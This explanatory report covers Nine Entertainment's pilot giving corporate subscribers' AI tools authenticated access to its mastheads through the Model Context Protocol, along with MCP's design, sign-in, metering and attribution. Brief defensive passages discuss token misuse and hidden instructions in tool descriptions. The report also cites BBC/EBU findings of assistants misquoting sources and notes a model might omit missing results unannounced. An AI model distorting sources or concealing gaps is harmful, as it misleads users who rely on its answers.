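# Nine's trial of AI access to its news through the Model Context Protocol

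## What Nine announced in November 2026

Nine Entertainment, an Australian media company, is running a pilot that lets corporate subscribers use its journalism in their own artificial intelligence (AI) tools. The pilot uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data sources and tools. When someone at a subscribing company asks the company's existing AI assistant a question, the assistant can fetch Nine's reporting to answer it. The pilot became public in the last week of November 2026. iTnews' *Nine trials AI access to news via MCP* was online by 25 November, and *Nine launches authenticated AI pilot for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) gave a fuller account on 27 November in ChannelLife Australia, a trade publication for technology resellers.

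Only licensed corporate subscribers can take part in the pilot. Nine calls these business-to-business (B2B) subscribers, meaning organisations that pay for their staff or systems to use its journalism. Nine says it is also planning AI features for consumers. The company has sold to whole organisations before. Its Campus Access product, described in Mumbrella's *Three strategic questions crucial to Nine Publishing’s future*, is a single licence that covers a university, and it started at the University of Sydney.

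The pilot covers five mastheads (newspaper titles, in print or online): the national business daily *The Australian Financial Review* (AFR), *The Sydney Morning Herald*, *The Age* in Melbourne, and two online titles, *Brisbane Times* and *WAtoday*. Nine Entertainment (2026) counted the same five as its mastheads in an August presentation to investors, so the pilot covers the whole group. Nine's free news site nine.com.au, its motoring site Drive and its television news are not on the list.

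Nine delivers the journalism within what it calls the subscriber's own enterprise environment, so staff can use it in the AI tool their employer has set up, without visiting a Nine website or opening a Nine chatbot. Access is authenticated, meaning Nine's side checks who is asking before it provides any content.

Nine already supplies its articles to companies through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to request data or actions from another. Each supplier's API is different, so a bank that wants news from Nine, share prices from an exchange and filings from a regulator has to write and maintain a separate connection for each. MCP gives those connections a common form. Lagonsin reports that Nine's pilot adds MCP as a layer alongside the existing APIs to reduce the technical work for customers. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Nine will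 withdraw the APIs.

### Nine and its newspapers

Michael West Media's *Media group lifts profit, maintains streaming focus* (2026) describes Nine as Australia's largest locally owned media group. Most of its income comes from television and streaming. It runs the Nine television network, the free streaming service 9Now and the paid streaming service Stan. ACMA's *Media interests* (2026), a register kept by the Australian broadcasting regulator, lists Nine as controlling commercial television licences in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Adelaide and Perth. Nine bought the billboard business QMS Media in March 2026 and completed the sale of its radio stations at the end of April.

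Publishing brought in about A$518 million of the group's A$2.2 billion revenue in the year to June 2026, a little under a quarter, according to figures in Nine Entertainment's *Nine reports revenue and profit growth in FY26* (2026). The mastheads have around 510,000 subscribers, but the company doesn't give a separate number for corporate ones. The pilot is part of digital publishing, which Nine lists with streaming and outdoor advertising among the businesses it expects to grow, while broadcast television shrinks. At the annual meeting on 6 November 2026, three weeks before news of the pilot, the company reported that digital subscription revenue had risen 7% in the September quarter and television revenue had fallen 6%, according to The Bull's *Nine Entertainment Shares Bouncing off Lows, Add 22% on Week* (2026).

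### Grounding, training and agents

The pilot supplies articles for grounding, a term Nine uses throughout its statements about AI. Grounding means giving a model source text when it answers, so that the answer is based on that text. It differs from training, which adjusts a model's internal parameters on a body of text before anyone uses the model.

Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, provides an example of grounding. *Nine, Microsoft sign Australian-first AI news content deal* (Lee, 2026) reports that, under an agreement announced in July 2026, Copilot can draw on the full text of Nine's masthead articles, beyond the previews that non-subscribers see. If someone asks Copilot about a company that the AFR covered that morning, the system can find the article and give its text to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from that text, without any change to its parameters.

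A thought experiment from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), published two years before Nine's pilot, illustrates training. In it, the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, trains a model called "NewsAgent" on its own past reporting. The old stories would shape the model's responses, but it would not look them up to answer questions, and its training would not cover later events. NewsAgent therefore also has real-time access to new reporting. This access is grounding, and it resembles what Nine is now testing.

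The distinction between grounding and training matters commercially. A tool that relies on grounding needs new articles every day, which suits a company that relies on subscriptions. Grounding also makes it easier, at least in principle, to show which article an answer came from, because the system retrieved that article to produce the answer. Training is the more contested use in Australia. Mediaweek's *OpenAI’s Australian AI pitch comes with a copyright catch* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants copyright law changed before it will consider training models there.

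An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, calling tools as it goes. An agent asked to prepare a banker for a client meeting might search the bank's files, look for recent news about the client, compare the two and draft a briefing note. Nine's stated aim of fitting its journalism into corporate "workflows" covers this kind of use as well as single questions typed into a chat window. An agent may request many more articles than a human reader would, possibly without anyone reading them in full, so a publisher that has always sold access by the reader has to decide what it is selling when an agent makes the requests.

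### What the executives say it is for

Matt Stanton, Nine's chief executive, presented the pilot as a way to strengthen the company's relationship with business subscribers and earn more from articles it already owns. In the statement that Lagonsin quotes, he argues that AI tools are "only as reliable as the context powering them" and that the pilot turns Nine's journalism into "live Business Intelligence". Business intelligence is the software industry's term for data that companies gather to guide their decisions. He also expects "durable, high-margin commercial opportunities" and says the pilot protects the value of Nine's intellectual property.

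The argument about reliability is sound up to a point, because a model is more likely to get the facts right when it has a well-reported article to draw on than when it relies on its training. But it can still misread an article or retrieve the wrong one, and Nine has published no test of how its customers' tools perform with and without its journalism. The expectation of high margins is plausible because Nine has already paid for the reporting, so each further sale costs it little. The size of those margins depends on the price Nine charges and the cost of running and supporting the service, neither of which is public.

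Tory Maguire, who runs Nine's publishing division, distinguished between two kinds of AI business. Licensing to a large platform, as in the Copilot agreement, "builds reach" among people who mostly do not subscribe. Maguire sees deeper value in serving paying corporate subscribers inside their own AI systems, because these customers already use the mastheads to make commercial decisions. Maguire wants the journalism to fit into corporate systems as easily as software that companies rent over the internet.

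This reflects a general worry among publishers about AI. If an employee gets the substance of an AFR story from an assistant that does not mention the AFR, the employer may eventually wonder why it pays for the AFR. Nine says the design will preserve its direct relationship with customers and keep its content identifiable. It describes the second aim as attribution (naming the source of a statement) and provenance (a record of where the text came from). Both aims are statements of intent. Lagonsin describes no mechanism that would make a customer's AI tool display Nine's name, and a tool that has received an article does not automatically credit it.

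Nine presents the pilot as part of a single AI strategy for three audiences. Copilot serves people who do not subscribe, the pilot serves businesses, and the planned consumer features would go to individual subscribers. Nine calls the pilot the first authenticated B2B service of its kind in Australia, which is a narrower claim than being the first publisher there to sell news for use in AI.

### A product still in design

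Nine has been designing and testing the service with a group of business clients. Maguire calls them "premier corporate subscribers", which suggests large accounts. He says Nine will scale the product in early 2027. So at the end of November 2026 some customers were using the service, but Nine had not opened it for general sale. Lagonsin does not say when testing began.

Nine describes the new layer as "plug-and play", which is a reasonable goal for a product built on a common standard. But Nine is still working out with its clients what the product should be, and large companies usually want their security and legal staff to examine any new connection before employees use it. No customer has yet said publicly how much work the service takes to install.

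Most of what people outside the pilot know about it comes from Nine. Lagonsin quotes two Nine executives but no customers, competitors or independent engineers. There is little reason to doubt the basic facts, such as the five titles or the use of MCP, because Nine knows them first-hand and would gain nothing by misstating them. Its claims about ease, speed and value are less reliable, because Nine is selling the product.

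Several details that a prospective customer, or an investor, would want are missing from the coverage:

- Nine has not named the clients in the pilot or said how many there are. Stanton had disclosed two licences with Australian companies by February 2026, as AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* recalls, and in August Nine Entertainment referred to multiple corporate deals. Those customers use Nine's journalism to ground their in-house models, which makes them obvious candidates for the pilot, but nobody has confirmed that they are in it.
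- There is no price, and no indication of whether MCP access comes with an existing subscription or costs extra. The basis for charging is open too. When UTS discussed the idea of publishers selling to AI companies through an API, it noted that a fixed sum is easier to count on than income that rises and falls with use. The same choice faces Nine here.
- The coverage does not list the tools on offer, in the technical sense of the functions that a customer's AI application can call. A service that only searches headlines would be a very different product from one that returns whole articles or filters them by company and date.
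- How far back the articles go is unknown. Nine has a programme under way to digitise its publishing archives in full, and both the *Herald* and *The Age* date from the nineteenth century. For a lawyer or an analyst tracing the history of a company, a deep archive could be worth more than the day's news. Nine has not connected the digitisation programme to the pilot.
- Usage limits could mean a cap on the number of requests, or rules on which employees and agents may make them. They could also govern how long a customer may keep the text, and whether it may train a model on what it retrieves. Nine speaks of protecting its intellectual property without saying which of these rules it applies.
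- Finally, Nine has released no results. There are no figures for how often the test customers use the service, whether their tools answer more accurately with it, or whether any of them intend to pay for the finished version.

Some of this may become public when the service goes on general sale, since customers will need to know at least its price and functions. Nine Entertainment is next due to report to investors on 24 February 2027. Those interim results will cover the six months to December 2026, and so include only about five weeks after the pilot became public. If Nine keeps to its timetable, the full-year results, due on 26 August 2027, would be the first to cover any period of wider sale. Even then, the income may be hard to identify, because the August 2026 presentation combined the mastheads' digital subscriptions and licensing in a single line of revenue.

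## How a company's AI tool signs in and retrieves articles through MCP

Nine has not published the design of its service, but the standard behind it, MCP, is public and defines most of the path a question takes from a company's AI tool to an article and back. Each version of MCP is named after its release date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The next is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), so the standard may change again around the time Nine expands its service.

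### Where the standard came from and what changed in 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at the company, which presented it as a replacement for custom connections to each data source.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as its founding contributors. The foundation's board controls budgets and membership, while MCP's maintainers keep control of the protocol's technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) both sign *The New MCP Roadmap* as lead maintainers.

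Shared governance matters to Nine because its customers use different AI tools. By the time of the transfer, ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini could all connect to MCP servers. Nine can therefore build one server and expect assistants from rival makers to work with it.

Before the July 2026 version of MCP, a client and a server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a version and a set of features. The server could then give the client a session number to include in later requests. A company running several copies of a server had to send each customer back to the copy that stored the session, or keep session data where all the copies could read it. The July 2026 version drops both the handshake and the session. Every request now carries its own version number and list of features, so any copy of the server can answer it. This makes it easier for a publisher to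 add capacity on a busy day, such as when dozens of listed companies report their results at once.

Model Context Protocol (2026) called this the largest revision since the standard's launch when it announced a near-final draft. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the other changes, including stricter checks during sign-in and new rules on how long a client may reuse a list of tools. The maintainers now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

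Nine has not said which version its server uses. A pilot that Nine designed during 2026 could have started on the previous version, from November 2025. That should cause customers little trouble, because GitHub (2026), a code-hosting company with its own MCP server, told its users in July that the official software kits for building MCP programs still work with older versions. Support for the new version also took time to reach some AI tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes support as still "being rolled out across Claude products" on the day of the release.

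### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program. The host is the AI application that a person uses. The server, run by or for the data's owner, answers requests. The client is a part of the host that connects it to a single server.

When an analyst at a bank uses the bank's own AI assistant, for example, the assistant is the host. If the bank has connected it to Nine, a supplier of share prices and the bank's document store, the host runs three clients, one for each server. The host also passes text to and from the language model, which may run on the bank's computers or at an outside company. Nine's server has no direct contact with the model.

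Under the standard's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should not be able to read all of it or see into other servers. Nine's server would receive the assistant's search terms, but not the analyst's original question, the bank's documents or the finished answer. Search terms can still reveal a lot. If a bank's takeover team searched for the same small company twenty times in a week, Nine's logs would show it, so a cautious bank would want its contract to cover what Nine records and who can see it.

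A server can run on the same machine as the host or remotely, over the internet. Lagonsin reports that Nine refers to access within a subscriber's own "enterprise environment", which could fit either arrangement. A remote server run by Nine is more likely, because new articles would reach every customer at once and Nine could cut off a lapsed subscriber without touching the subscriber's computers. The sign-in rules below apply to remote servers.

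### From the question to the answer

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which one program sends another the name of an operation to perform, along with the details. Before the analyst can ask anything, someone at the bank has to give the assistant the address of Nine's server. The client can then check which versions and features the server supports, although this step is optional in the July version.

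Next, the client requests a list of the server's tools, such as a search tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The tools listed can depend on the customer's permissions, so a bank that subscribes only to the *Financial Review* might see fewer tools than one that subscribes to all five mastheads.

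When the analyst types a question, the host passes it to the model along with the tool descriptions. If the model determines that a tool would help, it selects one and fills in the inputs. The wording of the descriptions matters commercially because, if the one for Nine's search is vague, the model may use an ordinary web search instead. Nothing in the standard gives one server priority over another, but the bank can set its own priorities, for instance by instructing the assistant to try Nine first for Australian business news.

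The client sends the call to the server, the server runs the search, and the host adds the result to the model's input. The model can then write its answer or call another tool.

The specification says that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call and that the application "should" show the inputs before sending them. It uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements. A bank that uses an agent to check the overnight news on 200 clients is unlikely to have someone approve each search.

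MCP separates failed calls that a model can probably correct from those it probably can't. If the model enters a date in the wrong format, the server returns an explanation in plain text, and the model can try again with a corrected date. A request for a tool that does not exist produces a more basic error. The server can also request more information, such as which company the analyst means when two share a name. The client gets the answer and repeats the original call with it attached.

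### Tools and resources

Besides tools, a server can offer resources, which are pieces of content with their own identifiers that an application can look up and read. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* describes them as "application-driven", whereas tools are "model-controlled". Nine's archive search would work well as a tool, because the model can choose what to search for based on the question. The morning's front page would suit a resource, because the bank could set up its assistant to load it at the start of each day, whatever the analyst asks. A search tool can also return links to resources, and the client can then fetch the ones it needs.

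A client can subscribe to a resource, and the server will notify it when the content changes. If the *Financial Review* corrected a story, an assistant subscribed to the article could fetch the new text. Search results are one-off copies and don't come with these notifications.

The MCP specification recommends using an ordinary web address as a resource's identifier only if the client can load the page directly from the web. A client without a website login can't load a subscriber-only story this way, so Nine would need its own form of identifier for the MCP copy. Nine could still include the web address for human readers.

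Nine has not said whether it offers tools, resources or both. Search is almost certainly a tool, because an application could not practically choose from a list of everything five mastheads have published.

### Signing in

MCP does not require servers to check who is asking, so a weather forecast server could answer anyone. Because Nine decided to authenticate its customers, it needs a separate part of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). This part builds on OAuth, a widely used method for giving one program limited access to an account in another without sharing the password. Instead, the program receives an access token, a string of characters that it presents with every request.

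A separate program, the authorisation server, issues the tokens. Nine could run it or use an outside identity company. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant through the whole process as it fetches a board presentation from a company's file store. For an analyst whose assistant has never connected to Nine, the same steps would look like this:

1. The client sends Nine's server a request without a token. The server refuses it with the error code 401 and can include the address of a document about how to get access.
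2. The client reads that document, which names the authorisation server. If the refusal contained no address, the client looks for the document in standard places on Nine's server, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) specifies.
3. The client fetches a document from the authorisation server with the addresses for signing in and collecting tokens. It must discard this document if the server named inside is not the one it meant to contact.
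4. The client identifies itself. Nine may already have registered the bank's assistant, or the client can supply a web address that holds a description of it.
5. The client opens the sign-in page in the analyst's browser. Its request states which MCP server the token is for and which permissions it wants. It also includes a scrambled version of a secret that the client has just generated.
6. The analyst signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
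7. The client checks that the code came from the expected authorisation server, if the response names its sender. It then exchanges the code, together with the unscrambled secret, for an access token.
8. The client repeats its first request, now with the token, and Nine's server answers.

The secret in steps 5 and 7 stops someone who intercepts the temporary code on its way through the browser from exchanging it for a token. Only the scrambled version of the secret passes through the browser, and unscrambling it is not practical. The check on the sender in step 7, which was optional until July 2026, defends against an attacker who controls one authorisation server and tries to trick the client into handing over a code from another.

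For step 4, the web address is the preferred way in the July version for programs with no previous relationship to identify themselves. That version is phasing out an older method in which clients registered themselves automatically. The two methods may not matter much to Nine, which has a contract with every customer. Dissanayaka considers advance registration appropriate where the two sides already know each other.

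#### A token for one server

Each token works at only one server. The client names that server when it asks for the token, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. Without this rule, a dishonest or hacked supplier could take the token the bank's assistant had sent it and use it to collect articles from Nine. Dissanayaka calls this kind of confusion the most common way attackers exploit MCP systems in practice.

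Under the same rule, if the MCP server gets its articles from Nine's existing APIs, it must use its own credentials there and may not pass on the customer's token. Every request would then reach the API under the MCP server's credentials. To know which bank had asked for which article, Nine would have to record this at the MCP server or send the customer's identity to the API in some other way.

#### Permissions

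A token also carries scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do. Nine might define one scope for recent *Financial Review* articles and another for the archive. If the analyst's token covers only recent articles and the assistant requests a story from 1998, the server refuses with a different error code, 403, and should name the missing scope. The client can then ask the authorisation server for wider permission. The standard defines this procedure but not the scopes themselves, so Nine has to decide whether its five mastheads need five scopes or one. That decision will depend on how it wants to package its subscriptions.

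#### Expiry and revocation

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says authorisation servers should issue access tokens that expire quickly, so that a stolen token is useful only briefly. The specification doesn't set an exact lifetime. A request with an expired token gets the same 401 error as a request with no token. The authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for a new access token in the background, so the analyst doesn't have to sign in again each time one expires.

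The same security rules include no procedure for cancelling an access token early, but Nine could refuse to renew it. If tokens lasted an hour and a bank's subscription ended at noon, the bank's assistant could keep retrieving articles until one o'clock at the latest. To end access at exactly noon, Nine would have to build a check into its server that compares every request with an up-to-date list of valid customers, which is a common design. Neither method would affect articles the bank had already retrieved.

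#### Agents without a user

An agent that runs overnight has no analyst available to sign in. The specification allows clients to use the application's own credentials instead of a user's. Nine's records would then identify the bank's software but not an individual reader.

### When the employer controls access

In the sign-in process above, each employee has to approve each server. At a bank with 3,000 staff and five data suppliers, that could mean 15,000 approvals, and someone would have to undo five whenever an employee left. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an optional extension that moves the decision to the employer's identity provider, the system that runs the single login staff use for email and other work software.

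An administrator at the bank first approves Nine's server for certain groups, such as the research and lending teams. When the analyst logs in to the assistant with a work account, the client requests a signed statement from the identity provider confirming that the analyst may use Nine's server. The identity provider checks the bank's policy and either issues the statement or rejects the request. The client sends the statement to Nine's authorisation server, which issues an access token without the analyst seeing a Nine sign-in page.

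Nine would keep control over access to its articles. Anthropic instructs suppliers that want to connect to Claude to have their authorisation server check the statement's signature, confirm that it came from the identity provider registered for that customer, and make sure it has not expired before issuing a token. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, still issues its own tokens with its own limits after it accepts an employer's statement. Under the same arrangement, the bank would decide which of its staff could use Nine, and Nine would decide what the bank's subscription covered.

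The employer's version of sign-in suits a publisher that sells to whole organisations. It also prevents a mistake that is especially likely with a newspaper, because some analysts will have personal subscriptions to the *Financial Review*. With ordinary sign-in, an analyst could accidentally connect a personal account to the bank's assistant. With the employer's version, people don't choose an account.

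According to the extension's documentation, when an employer withdraws someone's access, the change takes effect immediately. This is true of new tokens, but a token that Nine had already issued would probably keep working until it expired, unless Nine added its own check. In the published sequence, the supplier issues the access token and does not check with the identity provider again at each request.

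The maintainers declared the extension stable in June 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) named Okta as the first identity provider to support it, and Claude and the programming tool Visual Studio Code as early clients. It also listed seven suppliers, including Atlassian, Canva and Figma. All seven make software, and none is a news publisher. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* explains that at a company that uses Claude, an administrator approves a connection once and employees have it when they first open the application.

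Nine has said that customers authenticate securely, but not how. Its larger clients are likely to ask for employer-controlled sign-in, since banks and law firms already manage access to most of their software this way. Both Nine and the client's AI assistant have to support the extension for this. If a bank's assistant doesn't, its employees would have to sign in individually.

### One question from start to finish

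Suppose it is early December 2026 and the analyst asks what the *Financial Review* has reported about Brolga Freight, an invented transport company, since June. The assistant has already signed in and collected the list of tools, which includes one for searching articles. Nine's actual tools are not public, so the tool name and the fields below are illustrative, as are the articles. The outer structure follows the specification, with some routine fields left out. The model chooses the search tool, and the client sends this call:

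```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_articles",
    "arguments": {
      "company": "Brolga Freight",
      "masthead": "The Australian Financial Review",
      "published_from": "2026-06-01",
      "limit": 10
    }
  }
}
```

The model has turned "since June" into 1 June 2026, although the analyst might have meant the end of the month. It has also limited the search to ten articles and to the one masthead named in the question, so the search will miss anything that *The Age* reported. If the assistant follows the specification's advice and displays the inputs, the analyst can spot a wrong date before the search runs.

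Nine's server checks the token, runs the search and returns a result. Only one of the ten articles appears here:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "structuredContent": {
      "total_matches": 14,
      "articles": [
        {
          "headline": "Brolga Freight sells Perth depot to cut debt",
          "byline": "Jane Citizen",
          "date": "2026-08-19",
          "text": "Brolga Freight has sold its Perth depot for $84 million and will use the money to repay its lenders...",
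          "link": "(address of the article on the masthead's website)"
        }
      ]
    },
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host passes this result to the model, which can now write that Brolga sold its Perth depot in August for A$84 million to reduce its debt. The headline, byline, date and link arrived in separate labelled fields, so the assistant can easily credit the story and link to the original, if the bank has set it up to do so.

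The result also shows that the search found fourteen articles and returned ten. The model should call the tool again for the other four, but it might answer from the ten without telling the analyst that any are missing, which MCP does not prohibit. If the server had left out the total, no model could have detected the omission from the result.

If the analyst clicks the link, the browser opens the *Financial Review*'s website. The assistant's token works only at the MCP server, so the analyst needs a separate website login to read the page. Banks that buy MCP access will presumably want website logins too, so that an analyst can check the A$84 million figure in the published article before relying on it.

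Nine's server could record the time of the request, the token used, the tool called and the inputs. These records would show Nine that someone at the bank wanted six months of coverage of Brolga Freight, but not which of the ten articles the model relied on or whether the answer was right.

### What a common standard saves

Suppose five data suppliers want to reach the users of four AI tools. If every pair needs its own connector, that makes 5 × 4 = 20 connectors to build and maintain. With MCP, each supplier builds one server and each toolmaker builds MCP support once, which makes 5 + 4 = 9 pieces of software. The difference grows with each supplier or tool added. A sixth supplier, for example, would require four more connectors without MCP but only one more server with it.

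These figures describe a whole market. A single bank with one assistant and five suppliers would need five custom connectors or six MCP implementations, so MCP would not reduce the count. The bank still benefits because its suppliers build the servers and the assistant's maker builds the client, instead of the bank doing the work itself. Each supplier can spread the cost of its server over all its customers. Nine is in effect paying to make its journalism easier to buy. A bank that has written its own assistant would still have to add MCP support, although the official software kits reduce the work.

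MCP lets suppliers choose their own tool names and fields. Nine might call its date field `published_from` while another publisher calls it `start_date`. A programmer has to write code for such differences, but a language model can read each tool's description and work out what to enter, so much of the reduction in programming work comes from the model as well as from the standard. Later changes are also easier. If Nine added a filter for industry sectors, it would appear in the tool list and assistants could start using it without any new code at the bank.

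Conventional APIs remain better for some work. A program that copies every article about a set of companies into a database at midnight needs the same inputs and the same format each time, and making those requests through a model would add expense and a chance of error. This may be why Nine is keeping its APIs.

Even with MCP, each customer has to sign a contract with each supplier and add each server to its AI tools. Programs that follow MCP can also support different features, because extensions such as employer-controlled sign-in are optional. How quickly a bank can start using Nine's service will therefore depend partly on which AI assistant it has.

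### What Nine still has to design

MCP carries a question to Nine's server and brings the result back, but it doesn't specify how the server should find the right articles. The quality of the service will depend largely on how well the server does that.

Company names are hard to search for. A search for Nine could match every story that contains the number. Companies also change their names, and reporters shorten them or refer to a firm by its chief executive. With a simple keyword search, the model would have to try possible alternatives over several calls. A good search tool would link all these references to one company, perhaps through its stock exchange code.

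Ranking matters just as much, because the model can work only with what the server returns. Someone who asks why a company's shares fell this morning needs the newest story first, but the analyst in the example wanted everything since June, and a ranking that favoured the latest news could push an important story from July out of the top ten. The standard lets a server mark each item with a priority between 0 and 1, but the customer's application can ignore it.

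Nine also has to choose how much text to send. Ten full articles of 800 words each would send the model 8,000 words for one question, and the bank may have to pay its AI supplier to process them. Sending full text also increases how much a customer could copy or misuse. Nine could instead offer two tools, one that returns headlines and summaries and another that returns the full text of a chosen article. It would then send less of its journalism at a time and could count each article a customer opened. But the model would choose articles from their summaries, and the detail the analyst needs may be deep in a story it skipped.

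The way Nine divides its tools will affect metering, the measurement of how much each customer uses. MCP servers must limit how often clients can call their tools, but the specification sets no figure, and the core standard has no message for prices or bills. The July version makes counting easier because every request to a remote server now includes the tool's name in its header, which network equipment can read without opening the message. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests using these headers to meter traffic. Nine could also put the masthead in the header and count *Financial Review* searches separately from those of *The Age*.

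However, the number of calls is a poor measure of how much journalism a customer has received, because one call could return one full article or ten. To charge by the article, Nine would have to count the articles its server sends back. Even that count could be too low if Nine supplied articles as resources, because a server tells clients how long they may reuse a resource before fetching it again. The specification's example allows one minute. If Nine allowed a day, fifty analysts sharing one stored copy of an article could appear in its records as a single request.

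## What happens to the journalism inside the customer's AI tool

Nine has the most control over an article before its server sends it. The server can turn away a customer whose subscription has lapsed, cap the number of articles, or send a summary instead of the full text. Once the article arrives, the bank's software holds a readable copy, and Nine's server is not involved in what happens next. Lagonsin lists attribution, provenance and intellectual property protection among Nine's aims, and after delivery these depend mostly on the contract and on how the bank sets up its tools.

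### Where Nine's control ends

Take the analyst's search for Brolga Freight, the invented transport company, and follow one of the ten articles after it reaches the bank:

1. The client receives the text, and the bank's software may write a copy to a log.
2. If the bank rents its model from an outside company, a copy goes to that company's computers.
3. The host saves the conversation, including the model's answer and often the article itself, so that the analyst can come back to it.
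4. The analyst pastes part of the answer into a memo and saves the memo in the bank's document store.
5. The bank's internal search tool indexes the memo. Other employees' assistants can now find its contents without asking Nine for anything.
6. The analyst emails the memo to clients outside the bank.

None of these steps sends a message to Nine's server, so Nine can neither see them nor stop them.

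The copy protection that streaming services use would not protect articles inside the customer's AI tool. A service such as Nine's own Stan can send an encrypted film to a player that decrypts it for the screen and blocks copying. But a language model needs an article as plain text, and the program that feeds it to the model belongs to the customer. Encryption therefore protects the article only on its way to the customer.

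The version of Model Context Protocol before July 2026 included the principle that hosts "must not transmit resource data elsewhere without user consent". The user here is the bank's analyst, so the principle gives a veto to the customer, not the publisher. According to the same document, MCP "cannot enforce" this principle "at the protocol level".

Training is just as hard to prevent. If the bank kept every article that its assistants retrieved in a year, it could train a model on them, and the requests would have looked to Nine like ordinary research. Only a contract can forbid this, and it also has to deal with the outside company that runs the bank's model, with which Nine may have no agreement. Nine could require the bank to use only suppliers that promise not to train on the bank's inputs, and could reserve the right to audit the bank's compliance.

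The server can still make misuse slower and easier to notice. If each employee were limited to 200 articles a day, copying a large archive would take months, and an alert could flag an account that suddenly fetches thousands. Nine could also vary the punctuation slightly in each customer's copy so that it could trace a leaked article to the customer, although a paraphrase would remove the mark.

Nine's strongest sanction is to stop supplying new articles, which would hurt a bank that needs this morning's news. It would matter much less to a company that wanted only old stories, because the company could copy them during one subscription and then leave. If Nine adds its digitised archive to the service, the archive will therefore need tighter limits than the daily news.

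### Attribution and provenance

The bank or the maker of its AI tool writes the assistant's standing instructions, which largely determine whether an answer credits Nine. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* faced the same difficulty when it opened an MCP server to ChatGPT and Claude users in October 2026. *How Der Spiegel brings the Nazi party membership files into ChatGPT* (Langer, 2026) describes the magazine's task as steering a language model "it can't prompt".

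A publisher can use its tool descriptions or results to ask the assistant to name the masthead and link to the article, and models will often comply. But under MCP's safety principles, hosts should distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server. A request for credit reaches the model in the same form as an attacker's hidden instruction, so an assistant with strong defences may ignore both.

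Nine has a better way to get its journalism credited. As a condition of the licence, it can require a customer such as a bank to add a rule about crediting sources to its AI assistant's instructions. *Der Spiegel* has no such contract with the people who reach its files through a consumer chatbot.

Tracing an answer to its sources requires a record that lasts longer than the answer itself. The July 2026 version of MCP helps a little by recommending that servers identify themselves in every result and documenting a common way to attach tracing identifiers to messages. A bank that kept these details could connect an answer to the tool call behind it and to Nine's reply. It would also want to store the article's identifier and version, and the time of retrieval.

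All of these details are sent alongside the article's text, so an analyst who copies a paragraph into a memo loses them. Nine could digitally sign each article so that anyone could confirm that a stored copy matches what Nine sent, but the signature couldn't be used to verify a summary of the article.

Publishers and AI companies also lack an agreed format for this information. NISO (2026), an American body that sets information standards for publishers and libraries, announced in October that it would develop a metadata model for provenance and attribution in AI systems. Until customers' tools adopt a shared format, each may display Nine's labels differently or drop them.

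Even a visible link does little unless users open it, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The share could well be higher among corporate users, because an analyst who signs a memo has more reason to check than someone asking a chatbot about the day's news.

### How accurately AI assistants answer from news

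Attribution can harm a publisher when an AI tool's answer is wrong. The best-known evidence on how often answers are wrong comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In separate BBC research that the study cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

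The study involved 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, and told each assistant to use the organisation's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers. They checked the facts, quotations and sources, and looked for missing context, opinion presented as fact and opinions the assistant had added.

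The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. This category covers claims that the cited source does not support, answers with no source, and unverifiable statements about sources. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Some answers had more than one of these problems.

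Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate of sourcing problems would have been about 18%. The rate of accuracy problems varied far less, between 18% and 22% for all four assistants.

Results also varied with the subject of the question. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or involved intricate detail. A contested takeover is both kinds of story, with revised bids and conflicting statements over several weeks.

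#### Errors with the right source in hand

The failures most relevant to Nine are those in which the assistant cited an accurate article but misreported it. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a British man's exoneration, but the BBC story it cited said the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. The BBC journalist who assessed the answer thought it was unfair to the police and likely to draw an editorial complaint. In another answer, ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although its source attributed them correctly.

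Quotations were a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. A union leader had told the BBC that members could not afford "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity kept the quotation marks but changed the words to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". An analyst who pasted that into a memo would misquote the union leader.

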